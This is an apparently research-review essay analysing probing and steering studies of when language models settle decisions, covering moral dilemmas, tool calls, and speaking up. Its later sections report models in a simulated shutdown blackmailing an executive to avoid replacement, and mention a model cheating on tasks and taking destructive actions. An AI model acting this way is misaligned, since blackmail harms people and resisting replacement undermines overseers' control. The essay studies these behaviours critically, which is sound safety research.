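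Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the value axis to weigh competing signals. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes interventions that produce the expected decision through later computation that never occurs in normal runs. Like the context-or-memory knob, the value axis could override the competition between signals instead of taking part in it. Che and Wu also used different methods to fit the directions for prediction and for steering, so success at both doesn't show that a single variable is responsible. They say that identifying the model's own mechanism needs further causal tests.

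Their requests would suit such tests. For the third test, one could make the wasp nest more dangerous, or the user's need more urgent, and see whether each change alone moves the coordinate before the reply begins. For the fifth, one could hold the coordinate at its usual value while reversing the priority in the system prompt. If the replies still follow the new priority, the instruction is affecting them through something other than the coordinate.

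### Moral dilemmas without a choice

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes the bolder claim that models hold both sides of a moral conflict in tension instead of resolving it immediately. The paper calls this "understanding before choice". It uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

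Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per moral foundation on OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson also trained fifteen probes to do the same for dilemmas, one for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

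Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the dilemma direction lies in the plane defined by the directions for the two foundations in conflict, such as care and authority. On average, that plane contained 11.8% of the direction's squared length, compared with 4.4% for planes of two unrelated foundations. The two foundations contributed almost equally. Even with all six foundations, nearly 90% of the direction remained unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself, including its tension and its framing as a trade-off.

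But as the same paper notes, most of the remainder probably reflects the style of the text, because the foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are short narratives. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that the six foundations span, the dilemmas clustered with their related foundations instead of forming a separate group. The missing comparison is with probes for short narratives that involve one foundation and no conflict. If their directions have as large a remainder, the remainder for the dilemmas isn't evidence of tension.

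There is already reason to expect a large remainder. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson estimated directions for the same six foundations from a separate collection of moral vignettes. The cosine between the two directions for each foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. The squared cosine is the share of one direction that lies along the other, so each direction explained at most about 4% of its counterpart, although both were meant to represent the same concept. That comparison used only five vignettes per foundation and a different way of estimating directions, so it isn't an exact baseline, but it shows that changing the text alone can leave well over 90% unexplained.

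The equal contributions don't show that the network weighs the two claims against each other either. Each dilemma direction summarises a group of texts, so if half the stories favoured care and half favoured authority, the average could look balanced even though no single story was. If each story does activate both foundations equally, that shows only that both signals are present, as they are in the additive network.

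Most importantly, the models in the experiment make no choice. They read texts and never have to answer a question about them, and in the example the nurse has already acted. To support a claim about what happens before a choice, an experiment would have to include a choice and show that it depends on the two signals.

### Conflict between ethical frameworks

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did compare internal conflict with the models' answers. They trained probes on scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, including one for deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and one for utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. Near the end of the network, they calculated a conflict score for each scenario:

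conflict = |p_d − p_u| × the smaller of the two confidences

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the two probes, and a probe's confidence is twice the distance of its probability from 0.5. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.2, they differ by 0.7, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.42. If the second probe gives 0.45 instead, its confidence falls to 0.1 and the score falls to 0.045. So the score is high only when both probes have high confidence and their probabilities are far apart.

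Xu and colleagues took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of this score and had the model answer each one ten times. Answers varied more when the conflict score was high, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation, so the relationship across all scenarios is probably weaker.

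Difficulty could explain this, because hard or ambiguous scenarios may both confuse the probes and make the answers less consistent. Xu and colleagues say they have not controlled for difficulty. They also found that probes stayed highly confident when wrong about scenarios from another framework. Confident disagreement between probes may therefore mean only that one of them is being used on text unlike its training examples.

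Their later checks weaken the case further. The probes' predictions changed considerably when scenarios were reworded without changing their meaning, so the probes rely partly on the benchmark's phrasing. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. By contrast, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along directions for moral foundations reliably shifted models' moral outputs. This suggests some moral directions influence what models write, but it doesn't show that a network compares two of them before it answers.

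Even a correlation that remained after every control would be consistent with both the additive and the combining network, because random sampling makes either network's answers vary when the two pulls nearly cancel.

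## Decisions before and after written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far concern answers that a model gives immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first may still settle its choice while it processes the prompt. If so, researchers can search for that choice in the layers during that processing. Otherwise, the choice may depend on sentences the model has yet to write.

### Reading a tool call in advance

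Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models choose between calling a tool, such as a weather lookup, and replying without one. This choice can involve a conflict, because the available tools may be unable to do what the user wants. The study tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call tests when to call a tool. The other benchmark, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a supplied tool can meet with requests that none of them can.

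Esakkiraja and colleagues let each model reason and act, and recorded whether it called a tool. They trained a separate linear probe at each of nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written anything, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by its end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning agreed with those at its end more than 80% of the time, and the later predictions matched the model's action almost perfectly.

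Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. It may also just result from the choice of token to probe. Early in the reasoning, the model is often restating the request, and the activations at the probed token help predict the next word of the restatement. Later tokens can still use information from the end of the prompt by attending to it.

A similar dip appears when a hint conflicts with a model's own answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option, and kept the replies whose reasoning never mentioned the hint. Probes could identify the hinted option at the start and end of the reasoning but were near chance in the middle. The hint was in the prompt throughout, so the probes' poor accuracy in the middle doesn't mean the network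 had lost access to it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin could also predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted option. Their probes did this about as well as another model, GPT-5-nano, did from the complete reasoning. GPT-5-nano's performance was easy to match, however, because they had removed the replies in which the model acknowledged the hint's influence. The probes may also have detected how firmly the model held its own answer, since it should switch more often on questions it finds hard. In that case, they could predict the outcome even if the model had not yet decided.

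### What the prompt gives away

Chance is too low a baseline for the tool-call probes, as it is for the probes for system-prompt conflicts, because the prompt's wording alone may reveal many of the calls. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a constant guess of the more common outcome and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of their early signal goes beyond the prompt's wording.

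The way the benchmarks were built suggests that a text classifier could score well as a baseline. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) starts from human-written requests that a tool can meet, and uses them unchanged in the 1,295 test items where a call is correct. For another 1,295 items, a language model wrote a related question that the tool cannot answer, and for 1,062 it rewrote the request to omit a detail the tool needs. A classifier might therefore learn to tell human writing from machine writing. In 258 items, the prompt offers no tools. Ross and colleagues made their mismatches subtler than those in BFCL, where the wrong tools are often barely related to the request and simple word overlap could reveal the mismatch.

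But the probes predict what the model does, which often differs from what it should do, and a request's wording may be a poorer guide to the model's mistakes than to the correct action. A more informative test would use only requests that no available tool can meet. If a probe could identify the cases where the model calls a tool anyway, and a text classifier couldn't, the early activations would contain information specific to the model's choice.

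### Steering while the model reasons

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activation before reasoning in runs that ended in a tool call and subtracted the average in runs that did not. Adding this direction should induce calls, and subtracting it should suppress them. According to the paper's abstract, steering changed the action in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings, with reasoning switched on, the detailed results range from 11 to 79%:

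| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions at all, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance.

In one example, a user types "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B writes in its reasoning that it cannot play music, then gives the user that answer. With steering, it writes about the same mismatch, but adds that the user may want the song and that the available function is the volume control. It then sets the volume to 100.

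As with the steering towards the system prompt, these flips don't show that the model had decided before it began to write. The researchers took the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they added it while the model processed the prompt and at every token it wrote.

The results without reasoning support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-4B acted without written reasoning, the strongest steering suppressed 18% of calls on When2Call and induced 29%, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning. On BFCL, the figures were 20% and 27%, compared with 26% and 53%. Much of the effect probably builds up as the model writes, because turning reasoning on should have made little difference if steering mainly changed a decision that was complete before the reasoning.

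Steering may also have worked mainly on close decisions. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the examples that flipped had longer reasoning before steering than those that didn't. When Qwen3-4B was steered toward making calls on When2Call, the examples that flipped had averaged 420 tokens of reasoning, compared with 158 for the rest. A better test of early commitment would steer only at the last token of the prompt and not during generation.

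### Does the reasoning make excuses?

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises the change that steering causes. They used two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare each steered reply with the original. Both models assigned the same category to 161 of the replies in which steering induced a tool call. In 108 of these, the reasoning contained invented support, such as a value the user never gave, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. Suppressing calls more often produced hesitation. For example, when asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the steered Qwen3-4B reasoned that the tool might also need the state, and ended by requesting more information.

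"Rationalise" implies that the decision came first and the reasons followed. In the baby shark example, steering may instead have made the model more likely to write that the volume control was the right function, and that bad reasoning may then have caused the call. The judges' categories can't distinguish these possibilities, because any argument for an unjustified call has to invent or dismiss something.

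### Answers that need no reasoning

In an earlier study, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to distinguish answers that models reach before reasoning from answers they work out in writing. They gave yes-or-no questions to five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 9 billion parameters. These models can reason in writing when asked, but their developers did not specifically train them to deliberate at length.

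Probes could predict the answer before the model wrote its reasoning, but more accurately on some tasks than others. AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model for spotting anachronisms and judging whether behaviour is acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a statement about sports is plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning generally helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

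Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so most of those answers did not need the written text. But when the researchers inserted reasoning with an error that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52 to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. An answer can therefore be available before the reasoning is written and still change because of it.

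Steering along the probe direction flipped answers more often than steering along random directions of equal size. Some steered replies invented a premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. Others gave correct reasoning and then contradicted it, including one that noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then concluded that this was implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that such contradictions show that the written reasoning did not cause the answer to change. However, they steered every token after the prompt, including the final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have changed the answer directly.

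Many flipped replies were incoherent. In a random sample of 200, the judge model classified 108 as containing both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The fourth test described earlier excludes effects that occur alongside incoherent text, so the flip rates overstate how well the direction controls the answer.

In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering had a negligible effect compared with steering in random directions. Early probes were also much less accurate than in the other models, except on anachronisms, where AUROC exceeded 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason work out more of the answer in writing. But Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are also reasoning models, and steering did change their tool calls. Unlike those two models, GPT-OSS 20B sends each token through only some of its many sub-networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of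 their steering experiments because they thought this design required a different technique. The steering method may therefore explain the negligible effect.

### A decision that appears at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026) found almost the opposite timing in *Why2Speak*. They gave a model part of a group conversation and had it decide whether an assistant should speak up now, for instance to correct a factual error, or stay silent. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning.

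Mendi and Bent's study had more safeguards against prompts that give away the answer than the tool-call study had. Conversations that call for a correction differ from ordinary chatter in many ways, so a probe trained on both might learn only to tell the two apart. Mendi and Bent therefore trained and tested their probes within groups of conversations that involve the same kind of intervention. They also trained a classifier on the text alone, and chose which layer to probe without looking at the test data.

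With these controls, the AUROC for the decision was 0.664 before reasoning, close to the text baseline of 0.631. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. The sample is small, with 196 examples and four positions along the reasoning. On complete conversations, rather than the short extracts used here, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline.

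The high score at the end doesn't show when the network reached its conclusion, because by then the model may have already written that it should stay silent, and a probe can read that from the activations. The flat stretch before it matters more, but a linear probe at single positions could miss a decision that the network stores elsewhere or in another form.

The behavioural evidence is more direct. At moments when it should have stayed silent, Qwen3-8B spoke 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. The model's ability to stay silent when it should therefore depends on running it in reasoning mode, though not necessarily on what it writes there.

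To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Mendi and Bent replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, which changed 40.3% of decisions. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning and cutting the rest changed 27.7%, or 12.6 percentage points fewer. This effect is modest but hard to explain if the decision was already made and the reasoning had no effect on it. It also suggests that the first half contains considerations that affect the decision, even though probes can't yet detect the decision there.

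Mendi and Bent compared this model with a version they had fine-tuned to output its decision immediately. In that version, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.997. A score that high is nearly guaranteed when the decision is the next token, as it was with "Hello" and "Greetings".

### Why some decisions come early

None of these studies varied the task, the training and the controls separately, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The task is probably an important factor. GPT-OSS 20B's tool calls and its answers about anachronisms were easy to predict before it reasoned, but its answers on Cox and colleagues' other tasks were harder. A model can detect in one pass that an iPhone does not belong at the battle of Iwo Jima, which leaves little for the reasoning to settle. Qwen3-8B apparently can't determine in one pass when to speak, since it speaks almost every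 time. The decision to blackmail in a simulated shutdown also seems to form late.

Maths gives the clearest examples of answers that form during written reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of school-level maths problems and asked for an answer. After one step, the models could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right. The answers became available gradually as the models worked through the later steps.

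Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a similar method on harder problems in maths, logic and science. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. Gemma 4 26B usually reached this point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%. They left out problems that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often a model has decided before it starts reasoning.

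Because both models faced the same problems, Scalena and colleagues' comparison also suggests that training or architecture affects when a model settles on an answer. A model trained to check its work at length may settle early and keep writing, but the later text can still affect the answer. On a set of competition problems, altering half of the numbers that GPT-OSS 20B had written after the decisive sentence changed 28% of its answers, compared with 73% when the researchers altered half of the numbers before that sentence.

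Training for written reasoning does not explain the contrast between tool calls and speaking up, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family and both reason in writing. Differences in controls may explain some of the contrast. Mendi and Bent also got better results from their early probes, before they separated the kinds of conversation. The tool-call probes might lose some accuracy if researchers compared only requests with similar wording and equally suitable tools.

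Researchers could extend the tool-call experiments by forcing Qwen3-4B to act after each sentence of its reasoning and comparing each action with its final choice. If the first forced action nearly always matched that choice, even when the prompt's wording predicted that choice poorly, the evidence that the model decides early would be much stronger.

### Knowing that a tool is needed

Even an accurate signal in the activations may have little influence on the action. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* by checking whether models call tools when they need them. They gave Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They also had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question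 if it failed even once.

The models often called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this happened on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 76% of the problems where it needed one and 45% of those where it didn't, so it used the tool too often but did respond to need. Llama-3.2-3B called it for 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of the others, so its calls were, if anything, slightly less common when they would have helped.

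Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call it. They could often read both from the activations, although need was harder to read for factual questions. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, the two probe directions were almost at right angles, and the same was true in Llama-3.1-70B. When they traced individual questions, the most common error was that the need probe was right but the model's action was wrong, which they call a gap between knowing and doing.

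The angle between the probes does not explain the gap between need and calling. Probes for the same outcome can also lie almost at right angles, as the probes for system prompts did. And when need and calling are only weakly related in a model's behaviour, probes for them will tend to point in different directions, so the angle may just restate the gap.

"Knowing" is also a strong word for what the need probe finds. Long expressions and large numbers make arithmetic problems hard, and the network has to represent both just to read the problem. The probe may combine these features into a prediction that the network itself never computes, like the probe in the additive network. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether a tool was necessary, the answers tracked actual need poorly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every factual question.

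*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the probe result across more kinds of task. The researchers could predict from the end of the prompt whether six models would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Some of these predictions are easy, because the hard questions include invented people and events while the easy ones ask for things like the capital of France. The AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty, but these tasks came from 15 different settings, and the setting alone may be a good predictor of whether a model will fail.

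Steering along the direction for calling a tool corrected 66 to 100% of the mistaken actions in the two models Cheng and colleagues tested. They did not steer along the direction for need because, they argued, no output directly shows what a model believes. But the relevant output here is the tool call, which is observable. If increasing the need signal made calls more frequent, the network would be using that signal in its decision. The fifth test requires showing whether need acts through the call coordinate, which could be done by holding that coordinate fixed while increasing the need signal.

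The need signal is still useful from outside the network. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call when the probe predicted need and blocked one when it didn't. This cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The intervention replaces the model's decision with the probe's, so it doesn't show that the model itself had computed whether a tool was needed and then failed to use the result.

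One failure of this kind is visible without a probe. When Sun, Liu and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason, before acting, about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model would write that it was going to call the tool, then never produce a valid call.

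## Blackmail or restraint in a simulated shutdown

In a scenario Anthropic introduced in 2025, a language model plays an email assistant named Alex at a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace Alex with another system. According to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer tested sometimes turned to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

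A July 2026 case study examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 48 layers, during a simulated shutdown in which it could blackmail an executive. The model reasons in a scratchpad before it acts. Given the same prompt each time, it blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs and sent only honest emails in the rest.

### One prompt, two outcomes

Probes that predict tool calls may partly rely on how each request is worded. The simulated shutdown rules this out because every run starts from the same text, so a classifier trained on the prompt could do no better than chance.

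The design also limits when a probe could detect a choice. At the last token of the prompt, the activations are the same in every run, so no probe there could tell the runs apart. The activations diverge only once the system samples different tokens, so any difference between them comes from a difference in the text already written.

The prompt can therefore set the odds of blackmail but can't determine the outcome of a particular run. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict tool calls before any reasoning, but their prompts differed from one another. The late signal in Gemma thus doesn't show that a decision about blackmail takes longer to form than one about a tool call.

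*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier study by the same researcher, found that Gemma's blackmail rate varied widely with the system prompt. The rate was 28% by default, 15% with a safety instruction, and 61% with a statement that all strategies were acceptable. The case study's rate of 67% suggests that it used the permissive prompt.

### What the probes could read

The researcher checked 83 blackmail runs by hand, matched them with runs in which the model held back, and trained a separate linear probe at each layer. At the first mention of the leverage in the scratchpad, no probe reliably beat chance after correcting for the 48 layers tested. At the end of the reasoning, the AUROC was about 0.74. The signal was readable from about layer 10 and strongest around layer 19.

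Even a perfect probe might have found no clear signal at the earlier point. Suppose the first thoughts about the affair have split the runs into two equal groups, with a 77% chance of blackmail in one and 57% in the other. A probe that identified each run's group perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.61, because the rest depends on tokens the system hasn't sampled yet. The study had about 180 examples, so chance alone would give an AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.04. An AUROC of 0.61 would be hard to distinguish from the best chance result in a search through 48 layers.

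Whether Gemma notices the leverage also does little to distinguish the runs that end in blackmail from the rest. In the earlier study's default condition, a keyword search found that Gemma considered using the affair in 95% of runs, more than three times as many as ended in blackmail.

### A decision, or the text just written

As with the decision to speak up or stay silent, the late probe may only be detecting a plan that the model has already written in its scratchpad. It would be more interesting if the network's activations contained information about its next action that a reader could not easily get from the scratchpad.

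The case study has no text baseline that would separate these possibilities. Mendi and Bent's baseline wouldn't help, because their classifier received only the prompt. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models anticipate events in stories, has a more suitable design. Its text predictors receive exactly the text that precedes the probed position, and a probe counts as superior only if it beats two of them.

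An AUROC of 0.74 is also low for a decision that has already been made, and far below what Mendi and Bent's probes reached at the same point. Either Gemma's choice is still partly open then, or the probe misses much of what settles it. One could find out by restarting the model many times from the end of the same scratchpad. The choice is still open if the model blackmails in some runs and not in others, but the written text has already fixed it if the model nearly always acts the same way.

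In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this kind of resampling on the blackmail scenario with four other reasoning models. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail and restarted the model 100 times from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that Alex's survival comes first, were easy to remove, and the outcomes hardly changed when their content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. For a choice with odds like Gemma's, the measured effect would be less than 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

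In those models, writing a plan settles part of the choice. If Gemma works the same way, the late probe is probably detecting the plan, at least partly.

### Pushing and removing the decision direction

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researcher steered the model along the difference in means between blackmail runs and restrained runs. Pushing against this direction suppressed blackmail, but a random push of equal size suppressed it just as much by disrupting the model.

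A follow-up tested three layers and named the earlier ones in advance as the main test, to avoid choosing a layer afterwards because it happened to show an effect. Blackmail fell from 67% of runs to between 53% and 60%, a difference of only one or two runs out of the 15 in each condition, and it fell least at the layers named in advance. A sample that small would usually miss a real fall to 40%, so the result is evidence against a strong effect but does not rule out a moderate one.

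Removing the direction from all 48 layers cut blackmail to 0%, but it also cut coherence to 0%. All fifteen runs repeated the same few junk tokens until they hit the length limit. The researcher then removed five random directions, one at a time, and three of them also broke the model. The drop in blackmail is therefore not evidence about how the model decides whether to blackmail.

Removing one random direction out of thousands does surprisingly large damage, perhaps because Gemma's activations for different texts are so similar. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found that activations for different texts point in almost the same direction in Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model in the same family. If the same is true of the 12B model, the part that varies between texts is small compared with the part they share. Removing a random direction removes some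 of the shared part, and that change may be large compared with the varying part. Setting the coordinate along that direction to its average value instead would preserve the shared part and test more fairly whether the model needs the decision signal.

### A push towards calm

The researcher next built a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences that describe the same situation with opposite emotions. The table shows what happened when the model was steered along it at layer 16 during the scenario:

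| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double dose | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, single dose | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, single dose | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double dose | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double dose | 0% | 0% |

Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, and most of these percentages are consistent with 15. Assuming 15 runs per condition, steering toward calm reduced blackmail from 10 runs to 2, a drop that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if steering had no effect. Steering toward desperation raised it from 10 runs to 12, which could easily be chance. If incoherent replies never counted as blackmail, all 12 coherent runs under desperate steering were blackmail, which would be a clearer increase. But steering also affected which runs were coherent, so comparing only the coherent runs could be misleading.

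The random directions are a limited control because they left no coherent runs whose behaviour could be compared with that of the calm runs. They do show that a push towards calm damages the model less than a random push of the same size, but that might be true of any direction along which ordinary text varies, such as from formal to casual. The study has no random control at the single dose, where calm had its cleanest effect.

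*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used controls that would fill this gap. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, the chosen steering settings shifted behaviour by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Random directions of equal size had almost no effect. The same was true of directions computed after randomly swapping the two sides of the example pairs. Raj also scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. Applying this last control to the Gemma study would mean shrinking the random push until it did no more damage than the calm push, then counting how often the model still blackmailed.

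### How much coherence shows

Without the coherence scores, both the ablation and doubling the steering towards desperation would have seemed to prevent blackmail. But a model can write fluently and still have lost the abilities that blackmail requires, which include connecting the affair with the replacement, keeping the deadline in mind and composing a threat. Raj chose settings that kept losses on three standard benchmarks to about 3 points, but these settings still lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 10 points on average. The drop was clear in only 14 of 56 individual cases. It would help to know whether Gemma, when steered towards calm, still notices the leverage and handles ordinary email tasks well.

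Automatic measures of coherence can fail too. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), strong steering made Gemma 3 1B repeat single words. This text was highly predictable to a second language model, so it scored better than normal prose on the usual measure of fluency. The Gemma 3 12B researcher caught the false ablation result by reading the outputs.

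Steering toward desperation made the model incoherent sooner than steering toward calm did, but this may have little to do with desperation. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found the same asymmetry for other traits, with coherence collapsing earlier and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one.

### Two directions that overlap

The desperate direction and the decision direction have a cosine of about 0.75, but only one of them clearly changed behaviour. A push of length 1 along the decision direction moves the state by about 0.75 along the desperate direction and about 0.66 at right angles to it. The shared part is the square of the cosine, about 56%, so the two directions differ more than a figure of 75% suggests.

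If the desperate coordinate were all that mattered, pushing along the decision direction should have had much of the same effect. Results from another model support this expectation. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B along 960 directions, scaled to disturb unrelated text equally, and compared them with a direction that reduced sycophancy. Those with a cosine of about 0.69 to that direction had 91% of its effect on average, and even those with a cosine of 0.3 had 73%.

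A difference in layer or steering strength is therefore a plausible explanation. The researcher steered the emotion direction at layer 16 and the decision direction mainly around layer 19, where it was easiest to read, using a different scale for each. Raj notes that the residual stream's size changes with depth, so the same coefficient can have a strong effect in one layer and a weak effect in another.

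However, Luo and colleagues tested only one behaviour at one layer. Raj compared directions for different behaviours and found that the cosine between two directions only weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would change the other, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The cosine of 0.75 may also be misleading, because Jeong found cosine comparisons unreliable in models whose activations nearly all point the same way. A useful check would be to measure the cosine between the decision direction and the direction for an irrelevant contrast. If that were also near 0.75, there would be no need to explain the overlap in terms of emotion.

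Alternatively, the decision probe may partly be detecting emotion. Runs that end in blackmail may have more desperate-sounding scratchpads, in which case much of the difference between the two groups would reflect desperation. To test this, one could split the decision direction into the part it shares with desperation and the part it doesn't, then steer with each at layer 16 at matched strengths. If only the shared part changed the blackmail rate, emotion would be the better explanation.

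### The same scenario in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) had already reported steering this choice in a larger model. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. They tested an early, unreleased version of the model, which blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Jeong gives the resulting rates as 72% and zero.

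Anthropic's work supports the upward effect, which the Gemma study could not establish with 15 runs. It also shows that the "desperate" direction is active while Claude reads other people's desperate emails, then spikes as the model reasons that only seven minutes remain and chooses blackmail. The Gemma study adds a comparison with a decision direction, as well as coherence scores and random directions. It also uses an open model, so others can repeat it.

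Other emotions had less simple effects in Claude. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail. These results do not fit a single scale from restraint to blackmail, because strong steering towards anger changed the kind of action the model took.

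Gemma may be an unusual model for studying desperation. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), over 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma contained strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The similar result in Claude suggests that desperation's influence on blackmail is not unique to Gemma, though the size of the effect may be.

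### Emotion or situation

Anthropic describes the emotion directions as mostly local, meaning they track whatever emotion matters for the text at hand, including a fictional character's, and do not record a lasting mood. Its findings therefore don't quite support the claim that the model blackmails because it is in a desperate state. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that these representations also lack what matters most about emotions in animals, because they do not reorganise processing, narrow attention or shift motivation.

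Decoding an emotion does not show much either. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged fixed word vectors, without a language model processing the story, and still distinguished each of twelve emotions from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. The steering results are the stronger evidence because they show an effect on behaviour.

Peiris (2026) offers another reading of those effects in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. The network may represent the situation, such as an agent running out of options, and the emotion direction may affect behaviour because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion directions increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, while desperation rose before the model cheated on tasks it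 could not complete. These results count against a simple rule that negative emotion leads to bad behaviour, though different emotions could still have different effects.

The sentences in each pair in the Gemma study describe the same situation, which helps separate emotion from circumstances, but a desperate sentence may still imply that few options remain. Researchers could build a direction by contrasting calm descriptions of people who have few options with calm descriptions of people who have many. If this direction changed the blackmail rate as much as the emotion direction does, the result would support Peiris's reading.

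### How a small bias could tip the choice

Whatever the direction represents, steering along it could greatly change how often the model blackmails, even if the network has no stage where it weighs blackmail against restraint. Suppose the scratchpad contains 20 points at which the model might drop the idea of blackmail, with a 2% chance at each. It would then blackmail in 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of runs. If steering towards calm raised the chance at each point to 10%, blackmail would fall to 12% of runs, and if steering towards desperation lowered it to 1%, blackmail would rise to 82%.

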